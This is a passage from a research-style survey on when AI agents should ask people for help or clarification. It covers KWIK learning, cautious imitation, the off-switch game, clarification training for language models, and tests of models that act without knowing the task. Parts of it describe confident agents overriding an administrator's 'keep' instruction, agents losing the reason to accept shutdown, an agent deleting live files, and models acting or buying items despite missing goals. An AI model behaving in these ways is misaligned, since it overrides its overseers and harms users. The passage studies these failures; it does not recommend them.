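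If the hypotheses have more structure, the limit on requests can be much lower, even when there are infinitely many hypotheses. Suppose the penalty for a stretch of road is a weighted sum of three features, and the weights are unknown. The learner has seen that a stretch with features (1, 1, 1) has a penalty of 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) has a penalty of 1. A stretch with features (0, 1, 1) must then have a penalty of 2, whatever the other two weights are. The penalty for (0, 0, 1) is still unknown, so the learner has to ask. With d features and no noise, it never needs more than d requests.

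In Li and colleagues' version of this example, a program that settles on one plausible set of weights keeps taking a route that costs 13. It estimates that the best route costs 14, when it actually costs 12, so the program never tries that route and never discovers the error.

The limits are higher when a person's answers are noisy. If the person says "delete" to some kind of case only part of the time, the learner may have to estimate how often. With the standard method, estimating this to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 questions about that one kind of case.

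### The price of never being wrong

A learner that can't make mistakes sometimes has to ask about nearly everything. For example, "Delete the backup we discussed" can take 999 questions when there are 1,000 backups. A learner that is allowed one mistake can instead assume "keep" for each backup until someone corrects it. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies how the number of questions a learner needs depends on how many mistakes it is allowed. For any list of 1,000 hypotheses, allowing one mistake lowers the limit from 999 questions to about 63.

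An advantage of a KWIK learner is that it asks only about cases that actually come up. Programs that invent or select their own questions tend to pick the most ambiguous ones, and jessicat (2016) notes in *Reliable prediction* that these may be weird rather than informative.

All of these limits assume realizability, meaning that the correct hypothesis is on the learner's list. A KWIK learner notices when the answers have ruled out every hypothesis on the list. But this happens only after a contradiction, which is too late if the learner has already deleted a backup on legal hold because deletion was correct under all three readings.

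Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, found that learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems, when the best available hypothesis is somewhat wrong. Taylor and colleagues note that for rules that are weighted sums, the number of labels requested may then grow exponentially with the number of features. Without such errors, 20 features require at most 20 labels, but if the number doubled with each feature, it would exceed a million.

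Even assuming realizability, Taylor and colleagues knew in 2016 of efficient KWIK learners only for simple families, such as short lists of hypotheses and weighted sums of a few features, and not for neural networks.

### Copying a person cautiously

People don't always make the same choice in the same situation, so an assistant that takes over someone's work may need to learn how often they choose each option. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator to learn these frequencies from a demonstrator while both do the real work, with no practice runs and no way to start again. Earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts, which would mean that a self-driving program could start over after a crash.

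The imitator begins with a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model π gives the probability of every action a, given the history h so far. The weight of a model depends on how well it predicted the choices that the demonstrator made:

w(π | h) ∝ w(π) × ∏ₖ π(aₖ | hₖ),

where k runs over only the steps at which the demonstrator chose. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence about the demonstrator.

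It then ranks the models by weight and keeps the nth one if

wₙ ≥ α (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where α is a small number that the designer sets. These are the top models. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any top model gives it, and it asks with whatever probability is left:

P(do a without asking) = min π(a | h) over the top models,

P(ask) = 1 − Σₐ min π(a | h).

Suppose there are two models of what the administrator does with a certain kind of backup:

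| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Keep | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ask | – | – | 0.3 |

If Model 1 is right, the administrator deletes 90% of the time when the imitator asks. The backup is therefore deleted with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87 and kept with probability 0.13, close to the administrator's own 0.9 and 0.1. If the models were certain and contradicted each other, both minimums would be zero and the imitator would always ask, as a KWIK learner does.

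If the true model is among the top ones, taking the minimum ensures that the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Asking the demonstrator to choose adds P(ask) times the demonstrator's probability of that action. The action's total probability is therefore at most (1 + P(ask)) times the demonstrator's, and it is zero if the demonstrator would never take the action.

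If the two models start with equal weight and α is 0.01, the imitator drops Model 2 when its weight falls below 1%. If Model 1 is right, this takes about 20 answers, spread over roughly 70 backups. After that, the imitator never asks about this kind of backup. There is a small chance that unlucky answers make it drop the right model instead, and it would then stop asking even though its remaining model is wrong.

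Cohen and colleagues proved five results, all of which assume that the true model is on the list:

- The probability of asking falls towards zero, although the questions may never stop completely.
- The true model stays among the top models for good with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. In the two-model case this is 98%.
- If it does stay, the probabilities with which the imitator acts alone approach the demonstrator's.
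- The difference between what happens under the imitator and what would have happened under the demonstrator, averaged over all steps so far, also approaches zero.
- An event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge.

The last two also require an action to have the same effects no matter who chose it. The last one matters most for safety because it covers disasters that nobody listed in advance. If the demonstrator would almost never cause such a disaster, the imitator rarely will either.

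The method was tested on a toy problem about a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request, she decides on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Her probability of saying yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each combination of client and feature, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of her. A client leaves for good if the recommendations start to look clearly wrong.

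In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, give or take 53, and no client ever left. Most steps contained no client request, so it is fairer to compare that number with the roughly 12,300 requests per run, of which the travel agent had to handle about 4%.

The proofs promise far less than this. The first result limits the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities to

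|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. With the toy problem's settings, and equal starting weights, that is about 10⁵⁰. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible. The designer also has to set α well below the starting weight of the true model without knowing which model that is, and they offer no general guidance on how to do it. They acknowledge, too, that realizability is often out of reach, since a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly.

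### Learning from a mentor without causing a catastrophe

A program doesn't need a list of models to notice that a case is unlike any it has seen. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) used this idea in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, where a catastrophe is any harm that no one can repair. In each round an agent sees a case x, then either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he or she would do. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, the chance of getting through all T rounds is

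μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

This target is demanding because the probabilities of staying safe in each round are multiplied together. An agent that is 99.9% safe in every round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The agent never sees these probabilities, so it can learn about danger only from the mentor.

What the mentor does in one case has to say something about similar cases. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action in case x, then

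| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. In other words, an action that the mentor took in a very similar case is almost as safe here as the one the mentor would take now.

That isn't enough by itself. Suppose the cases lie along a line divided into many short sections, and knowing the mentor's action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in the next. If the agent asks in only a shrinking share of rounds, the sections can outnumber its questions, so it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but over a long run there are enough of them to make a catastrophe nearly certain, even though the mentor could have avoided one.

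The agent can succeed if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps weighted guesses about how the mentor acts and updates them by asking for help in a small random share of rounds. Before taking an action, it also asks for help if the current case is too different from every earlier case in which it saw the mentor take that action. The updated guesses make wrong actions rare, and the similarity check makes each one nearly harmless, because the mentor took the same action in a similar case. As the planned run gets longer, the total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero.

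An agent can also avoid catastrophe by never doing anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier work by adding a reward that the agent has to earn in a world where some moves are permanent. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier measures compare an agent only with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up, so an agent that ruined everything on its first move could still get a perfect score.

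Their agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and the number of queries is sublinear, meaning that the share of steps on which the agent asks approaches zero as the run gets longer. This can take a very long time. The bound on the number of queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, this gives:

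| Features | Share of steps with a query in a run of a million | Length of run needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is only barely sublinear when n is large. Their agent starts with no knowledge and may have to ask for help in every region of the space of situations. They expect that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of queries.

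The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor, so it can be reckless if the mentor is. The mentor has to be available at every step, answer before the agent acts, and always do the same thing in the same situation. The agent asks mainly in unfamiliar situations, where a real mentor may also be less reliable.

The agent also has to measure similarity correctly. Two backups may have the same age, size and machine, but if only one is on legal hold, deleting that one is far more dangerous. Local generalization fails here unless the description of each backup includes the hold or something correlated with it. Plaut and colleagues argue that a good description would separate such cases, and they point out that the agent only needs to detect unfamiliar cases, not build the description itself. They acknowledge that detecting them reliably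 is a major open problem.

### Why a confident agent stops asking

None of these learners calculates whether a question is worth asking. An agent could instead ask only when the expected benefit of the answer, its value of information, outweighs the burden of asking. This spares the person pointless questions, but it also means that the agent's confidence determines when it stops asking.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell studied a simple case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Let U be the action's value to the person, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is better than the best of the other two options by

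E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This difference is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is uncertain about the goal therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain, and weakens if the person makes mistakes.

Suppose that deleting a backup is worth 1 if the administrator wants it gone and −10 if not, and that keeping it is worth 0. If the assistant is 95% sure the administrator wants it gone, deleting it has an expected value of 0.45, while letting the administrator decide has an expected value of 0.95. The chance to object is therefore worth 0.5. If the assistant is 99.9% sure, that chance is worth only 0.01. If the administrator also makes the wrong decision one time in twenty, an assistant that is more than about 99.5% sure expects to do better by deleting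 the backup without letting the administrator decide.

The general argument has five premises:

1. The agent does whatever has the highest expected value, given what it believes the person wants.
2. It treats the person's answer only as information, so the answer has value only if it could change what the agent does.
3. Asking costs something, such as a delay, an interruption or the risk of a wrong answer.
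4. As evidence comes in, the agent becomes so confident that another answer is worth less than it costs.
5. An agent can become confident of the wrong goal, for instance because the right one was never among its hypotheses.

Such an agent can therefore stop asking while it is still wrong, and may then override an objection. Suppose the administrator sees the assistant about to delete backup D, which is on legal hold, and tells it to keep D. If the assistant assumes that one answer in ten is wrong, this reply has a probability of 0.1 under each of its three readings, because it would be a slip under all of them. The reply doesn't change the probability of any reading, so the assistant deletes D.

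Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that uncertainty about human values is not enough to make an AI keep accepting correction, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference on an Arbital page of that name. Uncertainty gives the AI a reason to gather information, but once it has learned all it expects to learn from people, it has no further reason to let them stop it. It may also find ways of learning what people want that don't leave them in charge.

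An agent that has learned the right goal no longer needs to ask, and the results on KWIK learning and cautious imitation describe conditions under which an agent is likely to reach that point. But those conditions include realizability, which fails in the case of the legal hold. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives small examples in which a programmer's error in describing the possible rewards removes the agent's reason to obey a shutdown command.

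Russell has argued for giving the machine very broad initial beliefs, so that it doesn't rule out what people really want. This contradicts the fifth premise, and it helps, but how much depends partly on how often the assistant expects the administrator to slip. Suppose the assistant assigns a 1-in-200 chance to the administrator wanting to keep D for some reason the assistant hasn't thought of. If it expects slips one time in 100, the reply "keep D" raises that chance to 33%, and the assistant obeys. If it expects slips one time in ten, the reply raises the chance to only 4%. Deleting D still has the higher expected value, so the assistant deletes it.

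Paul Christiano disputes the second premise. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he argues that an agent could learn that people want to stay informed and in control, and could respect that wish for its own sake. It would then have a reason to ask even when it could predict the answer. The agent has to learn this preference correctly too, but Christiano expects an agent that gets it roughly right to help people correct the remaining errors.

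### Asking by rule

Another way to avoid the problem is to make the agent ask under fixed conditions, whether or not it expects to benefit. This works only if the conditions don't depend on the same mistaken beliefs. Here is what each approach would do about backup D, if it is on legal hold and the assistant has only its three readings:

| The assistant asks when | Would it ask about D? | When do the questions end? |
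|---|---|---|
| its readings disagree (KWIK) | no | when the surviving readings agree on every case |
| its top models give different probabilities (cautious imitation) | no | when the top models agree |
| the case is unlike earlier ones (learning with a mentor) | yes, unless D resembles a backup that the administrator has already had it delete | when earlier answers cover the cases that come up |
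| the expected benefit exceeds the cost | no | when the assistant is confident enough |
| it is about to delete something permanently | yes | never |

KWIK learning and cautious imitation are also rules, but they depend on the assistant's hypotheses, so they fail on D for the same reason expected benefit does. The rule in the last row depends on what the action does, not on what the assistant thinks the administrator wants. Its drawback is that the administrator has to answer 1,000 questions for 1,000 permanent deletions, whereas a KWIK learner with three readings asks at most two.

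An assistant could use both approaches, deciding whether to ask by expected benefit when an action is easy to reverse and by a fixed rule when it is permanent. It would still have to recognise which actions are permanent. The coding agent that reportedly deleted a developer's live files mistook them for part of a test area, so a rule about permanent deletions might not have stopped it if the agent had to apply the rule itself. A storage system could avoid relying on the agent's judgment by holding every deletion until the administrator confirms it. If the system also kept deleted files for a month, fewer mistakes would be permanent.

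## How language models turn rival readings of an instruction into questions

A storage system that holds every deletion for approval can catch a mistake, but the assistant still has to find out what the administrator meant by "old". To ask, it needs readings to compare. So far H1, H2 and H3 were given in advance, but a language model can produce its own readings by answering the same request many times in different ways.

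### Sampling readings and finding a question that splits them

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, turn this into a six-step loop:

1. Sample several solutions that fit everything the user has said so far.
2. Have the model write several candidate questions.
3. Work out the answer to each question under each solution.
4. Score each question by how evenly its answers divide the solutions.
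5. Ask the user the question with the highest score.
6. Add the question and the answer to the request, then start again with fresh solutions.

The score is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of sampled solutions that give answer k. This is the information gain from earlier, with every sampled solution counted as equally likely.

Suppose the assistant samples 20 plans for the old backups. Eight delete every backup past some age limit, six do the same but keep each machine's newest backup, four keep only the newest backups, and two delete the backups of retired machines.

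| Question | "Yes" | "No" | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should every machine keep its newest backup? | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Does it matter how old a backup is? | 14 | 6 | 0.88 |
| Did you mean only the retired machines? | 2 | 18 | 0.47 |

The assistant asks the first question, and either answer discards ten plans.

Telling the model to ask its best question would be simpler, but to choose that question well, the model would have to compare all the possible solutions without writing any of them down. Kobalczyk and colleagues suspected that models are better at writing solutions than at making this comparison, partly because the text they learn from contains few clarifying questions.

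They tested this with a version of Twenty Questions. A model had ten questions to identify an animal, with no list to choose from. For each turn it wrote five candidate questions, along with 20 animals that fitted the answers so far. The researchers then had it rank ten guesses, and scored it from 10 if the right animal came top to 0 if the animal was missing. These are the average scores after ten questions, for 15 animals:

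| How the model chose its questions | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote one question and asked it | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Wrote five and picked one by its own judgement | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Sampled animals, equal weights | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Sampled animals, weighted by the model's own probabilities | 4.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

Sampling with equal weights did best for all three models, though GPT-4o-mini did almost as well when it relied on its own judgement. All three models are now old, and a current one may gain less from this sampling.

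Surprisingly, the model's own probabilities made things worse, and Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that they are a poor guide to what a particular user has in mind. The choice of animals may have contributed, since the 15 included a pangolin, a platypus and an emperor scorpion. A player who tends to think of dogs and cats might do better with the weighted version. Equal weights lose information when the probabilities are sound. With one copy each of H1, H2 and H3, questions about backups A, B, C and F all split the readings two to one and score 0.92 bits, so the assistant can't tell that A is the best choice.

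Sampling also introduces errors. As the number of answers grew, GPT-3.5-turbo more often listed animals that contradicted them, so the program had the model check each animal against every answer twice and replace those that failed. If the solutions are programs, a computer can do this check by running them.

### Running rival programs on the same input

Researchers compared programs this way before language models could write code. In programming by example, a user gives a few inputs with the right outputs, and the computer searches for a program that fits them. If the user turns "Ada Lovelace" into "Lovelace", the program might take the last word or the second word. The name "Mary Ann Evans" distinguishes the two, because its last word is "Evans" and its second word is "Ann".

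The idea of a distinguishing input goes back to *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010). Their system finds two programs that fit all the examples and an input for which the programs give different outputs. This is the distinguishing input, and its correct output rules out at least one of the programs.

*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) brought the idea to ordinary users. As many as 10³⁰ programs can fit a few examples, and Excel's FlashFill feature used the one it ranked highest. An author of Excel textbooks warned that most results would be fine but that users might miss the exceptions. Mayer and colleagues' system runs the competing programs on the user's own data and asks about entries where their outputs differ, so users don't have to judge invented cases. People made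 fewer errors with it and took no longer. They slightly preferred answering questions to browsing the programs, even though earlier users had wanted to see the programs.

Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-theoretic User Interaction* that choosing the best input is hard in general, so they used a greedy method based on information.

With a language model, the user can describe the program in words, and the model writes both the candidate programs and the tests that might separate them. TiCoder, which *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced, works this way. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, illustrate it with a request for a function that accepts lowercase words joined with an underscore. The user means exactly two words. In a slightly simplified version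 of their example, the model writes three programs:

| Does the function accept this? | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 (correct) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello_world | yes | no | no | 1/2 |
| aa_bb_cc | yes | yes | no | 1/2 |
| aa_bb | yes | yes | yes | 0 |

The score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger one. If none of the programs crashes, it ranks yes-or-no tests in the same order as the entropy score does. The third test doesn't separate the programs, and the first two tests have the same score. If TiCoder asks about "aa_bb_cc" first, the user's "no" removes Programs 1 and 2. If it starts with "Hello_world", the "no" removes only Program 1, so TiCoder must also ask about "aa_bb_cc" to remove Program 2. Without any answers from the user, TiCoder would rank programs by how many of the model's tests they pass, which would put Program 1 first.

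Fifteen programmers, some from industry and some from universities, tried to find the one correct program among five. They succeeded 40% of the time when they just saw all five, and 84% when TiCoder first asked them whether two tests were right. With TiCoder, they also reported less mental effort and were no slower.

A third version hid the expected output and had people supply it. The success rate was 64%, which wasn't significantly better than with no questions. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the answer for 1, 2, 4, 6 correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. TiCoder discards any program that conflicts with a person's answer, so a mistake like this removes every correct program.

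Kobalczyk and colleagues also tried their loop on programming problems, using a reference program to answer the questions. On HumanEval, a set of simple problems, four yes-or-no questions chosen by GPT-3.5-turbo raised its share of correct programs from 44% to 71%, and four chosen using the score raised it to 86%. The stronger GPT-4o-mini reached 80% with its own questions and 82% with those chosen using the score. On harder problems, its gap was wider, at 63% and 75%. Some of the improvement has nothing to do with ambiguity, since worked examples also help a model with clear problems.

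### Rewarding a question for the information it brings

Sampling takes many calls to the model for each question, and it doesn't determine whether the model should ask at all. Several groups have instead used reinforcement learning to train models to ask. The model tries several conversations for each request, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so what the model learns depends on how the conversations are scored.

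*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents a method called CIGAsk. In one example, a user asks "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", got no useful information from the reply and answered incorrectly. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly.

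CIGAsk adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct final answer. The first measures how much the user's reply helped:

log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without it).

A copy of the model that doesn't change during training supplies the probabilities. If the reply "2019" raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the difference in natural log probability is 1.39. If the reply merely repeats the question, the difference is near zero. CIGAsk caps the difference at 2 and multiplies it by 0.3.

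That reward can't teach a model that never asks, because there is no reply to score. The second reward therefore depends on whether asking was called for:

| | Asked | Didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

On 1,952 questions about financial tables, a 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Without the second reward, it did so for only 17% of the ambiguous questions. Without the first reward, it still did so for 76% of them, but its answers afterwards were less accurate, scoring 0.70 instead of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1.

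Because the model asks about 26% of clear questions, and only about 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous, about six in ten of its interruptions would be unnecessary. In a thousand questions, it would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones.

A similar reward suits assistants that act as well as answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, treat clarification as an update of the model's beliefs about the user's goal G. If a question Q brings the answer A, the reward is

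log P(G | Q, A) − log P(G),

divided by the length of the written goal. Asking nothing earns zero. By Bayes' rule, the difference equals log [P(A | G, Q) / P(A | Q)], which compares how likely the answer was under the true goal with how likely it was overall.

In the backup example, suppose the assistant asks about F and the administrator means H3. The answer "keep" was certain under H3 but had a probability of 0.2 overall, so it scores log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits. If the administrator means H1 or H2, the answer "delete" scores 0.32 bits. The average, weighted by the probabilities of the three readings, is 0.72 bits, which equals the information gain of asking about F. A model trained on many such cases can therefore learn to ask informative questions without calculating the average each time.

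If the simulated user were too helpful, the model could earn the reward with any vague question. Deng and colleagues' simulated user reveals details only when the question is specific and relevant.

Researchers trained a small model to monitor an agent serving simulated shop and airline customers, and to ask a question when needed. Across five different agents, the small model raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%, asking about 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times its size asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate slightly. The gains for individual agents are less certain. The airline test had only 50 tasks, so one agent's rise from 14.3% to 17.3% amounts to only one or two more successful tasks. That agent succeeded only 18% of the time even when it had the user's full instructions from the start, so better questions could hardly have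 helped it much more.

The two groups disagree about which model should do the scoring. Deng and colleagues use the model they are training, so the reward reflects its current beliefs, and report that training was stable. In the CIGAsk experiments, replacing the frozen copy with the model in training cut the share of ambiguous questions the model asked about from 87% to 23%. The tasks and training methods differ, so neither result settles which choice is better.

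### Rewarding a question for a better outcome

As the disk of F-type backups showed, the most informative question isn't always the most useful one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, therefore train an agent with a method, also called CLEAT, that measures what a question adds to the result:

value of asking about z = expected score if the agent asks about z and carries on − expected score if it just carries on.

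To estimate this, the researchers run the task several times from the same point with the same hidden goal, including the question in only some of the runs. The agent can still ask its own questions in the other runs, so a question gets no credit for something the agent would have found out anyway.

This resembles the value of information from earlier, but that calculation assumes that the machine makes the best possible decision once it has the answer. CLEAT measures what the agent actually does, which may include ignoring or misusing the answer. The value of a question changes as the agent improves, so CLEAT trains the agent alongside a second model that predicts these values. In use, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero.

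With an agent of 4 billion parameters, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings that Huang and colleagues tried. It scored 63.7% in a travel-planning task, against 50.5% for the next best method, but its lead was under one point in some other settings. The researchers also tried using information gain to choose which questions the agent practised during training. This did worse than using predicted value in all six settings where they compared the two, and worse than no guidance in two of them. They suspect that informative questions used up turns that the agent needed for the task.

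It's hard to see how CLEAT could learn from real users, because nobody can return a person to the same point in a conversation to see what happens without the question.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used less computing to develop CLARITI, a model that asks about incomplete software bug reports. Running a coding agent to the end for every practice question would have taken too much, so they first studied which questions help.

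Removing various kinds of information from bug reports lowered the agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7% over 700 cases. Details of the error, such as the message the program printed, seemed to matter most, followed by information about how to fix the problem and then the behaviour the user expected. The ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap. A useful question must also be one the user can answer. "Which Python version?" is fine, but few people who report a bug could describe the internal state of a cache.

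CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores:

- the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer
- the share that aren't generic or repetitive
- the share that the user can answer, which here means that the original report contains the answer and the shortened one doesn't
- the average importance of the kinds of information requested.

The model has to pass each stage before the next one counts. Otherwise it could ask about things already in the report, and any user could answer those questions.

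The coding agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs in 250 shortened reports when no questions were asked, and 41.6% when it had the full reports. It fixed 35.6% with questions from GPT-5 and 36.8% with questions from CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters. CLARITI's questions led to only three more fixes than GPT-5's, but it asked fewer of them, an average of 3.0 compared with 5.1. When the researchers left out the score for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, only two percentage points higher than with no questions.

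By the researchers' own measure, users could answer only about 37% of CLARITI's questions, much the same as for GPT-5. The measure may be too strict, since a real user might know things that aren't in the report, or could run a command and send the output.

All four methods rely on simulated users and on training data that contain the right answer or the user's full goal. The models learn to ask about the kinds of gaps that those data contain, but real users may leave out other things.

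### Unclear rules for the models themselves

AI companies also write general rules for how their models should behave, and these can be as ambiguous as any request. Suppose a company tells its assistant never to delete a customer's only backup, and a customer has a second copy on a broken disk. If several models read the rule and half of them delete the working backup, the rule probably needs revising. This is query by committee too, but the question goes to the company that wrote the rule instead of the user.

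Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated situations in which a model has to favour one legitimate value over another, and compared the responses of twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Strong divergence was a good predictor of problems in the written rules, including contradictions and ambiguous passages. It doesn't prove a problem exists, though, because companies train their models on different rules and may want different behaviour.

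*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows from law, where legislators can amend unclear statutes and courts follow conventions for interpreting them. The researchers had a panel of models apply rules to 5,000 situations from real chatbot conversations. Rewriting the unclear rules made the panel's judgments more consistent, and so did telling the models how to interpret the rules.

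Consistency is easier to measure than correctness. If a rewritten rule says that a copy on a broken disk counts as a backup, every model may agree, even if its authors meant the opposite. Disputed cases help find the unclear clause, but the rule's authors still have to decide what it should mean.

### Readings that the model never produces

The model's samples may not include the user's own reading. If none of the assistant's 20 plans makes an exception for legal holds, the assistant won't ask whether the user wants one.

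More samples help if the reading is unusual but still possible for the model to produce. If each sample independently has a chance q of containing it, the chance of missing it in N samples is (1 − q)ᴺ. A reading that appears in 5% of samples will be absent from a set of 20 samples 36% of the time, but from a set of 100 less than 1% of the time. If it appears in only 1% of samples, a set of 100 will miss it 37% of the time. More samples will not reveal a company's private convention if the model has no information about it.

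Fakhoury and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 to generate 100 programs for each of 427 short coding problems. For about 13% of the problems, none of the 100 programs was correct, so no question could have led TiCoder to a correct one. Some of those failures came from the model's limited skill rather than a misreading, and newer models write much better code.

Asking for variety helps too. When Kobalczyk and colleagues told the model to make its animals diverse and representative, a wide range of questions divided a set of ten more evenly. The effect was much smaller with 30 animals.

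The objection is weaker when the program draws new samples after every answer. In Twenty Questions, the program used the 20 sampled animals only to choose the next question, so the right animal didn't have to be among them. Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the questions on a separate list of 500 animals, and those chosen this way narrowed the list faster than the model's own questions. Similarly, an administrator with an unusual rule can usefully answer whether every machine should keep its newest backup, even if none of the plans matches that rule exactly. TiCoder sampled its programs only once in these tests, so it couldn't later find a correct program missing from that sample.

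The form of the question also affects how much the assistant learns. If the user says "no" to a proposed output, all the programs that give some other output remain, including wrong ones. If the user supplies the output instead and no program produces it, the assistant learns that its whole list is wrong and can start again. People in the TiCoder study made more mistakes when they had to supply the output, so an assistant could offer simple choices most of the time and include "something else" as an option.

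Using several models instead of one protects less than it seems to, because the models are trained on much of the same text and may all interpret "old" as "past some age limit".

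## Whether language models ask when they should

A language model that can list several readings of "old" may still pick one and start deleting. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites two other 2026 studies in which models could recognise an ambiguity without asking about it.

Models can fail in three ways, and each needs a different kind of test:

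| Failure | What to count | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Asking too little | actions taken while something important is missing | requests with information removed |
| Asking too much | questions about clear requests, or rounds of questions before the work starts | requests with nothing missing |
| Asking about what doesn't matter | important facts learned, compared with similar facts that change nothing | a way to work out which facts matter |

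No single score measures all three. An assistant can avoid asking too much by never asking, or learn every important fact by asking about everything and exhausting the user.

The wording of the test also matters, because a model may ask only when the prompt includes a warning that information may be missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, one prompt includes a warning that critical information may be missing and an instruction to ask the user.

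### Acting when the task says "xxxx"

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether models ask too little by taking away the task itself. They collected 400 situations from the middle of text-based tasks in three simulated settings: a household, a science lab and an online shop. In each situation they replaced the description of the task with "xxxx" and left everything else alone, including the agent's earlier actions. The prompt said that the model could either act or ask the user a question. Each model responded ten times to each situation, and these are the shares of responses in which it acted:

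| Model | Household | Science lab | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

In all its other responses, GPT-5.6 Sol asked for the task.

Models acted more readily when the situation suggested a next step. In the household, an agent that has picked up an object and walked to a cupboard will probably open the cupboard. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses to situations like this, but in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a place. An agent that has just deleted nine backups from a folder of ten would have a similar cue to delete the tenth.

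Some models noticed that they lacked information but acted anyway. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted 960 times in the online shop, and 920 of those times it first wrote that the user's requirements were missing or unclear. GPT-5.4, which graded the responses, judged that all 920 actions depended on details the model didn't have. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated the goal. It reasoned that the user probably wanted grey curtains because it had already selected them, and it bought them.

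Acting isn't always a mistake, since looking inside a drawer could serve many goals. The experiment shows that models tend to continue a familiar sequence, but users rarely send "xxxx" halfway through a job, so it doesn't show how often this would harm a real user.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the tendency comes from training on recorded demonstrations. If a recording ends with a purchase, a model can predict that step by comparing the product with the request, or by learning that a purchase usually follows the choice of a colour. Both rules fit the recordings, just as "get the coin" and "go to the end" both fit the training levels in CoinRun. When Liu and colleagues trained seven models on such recordings, attention to the task description generally fell and attention to the current situation rose.

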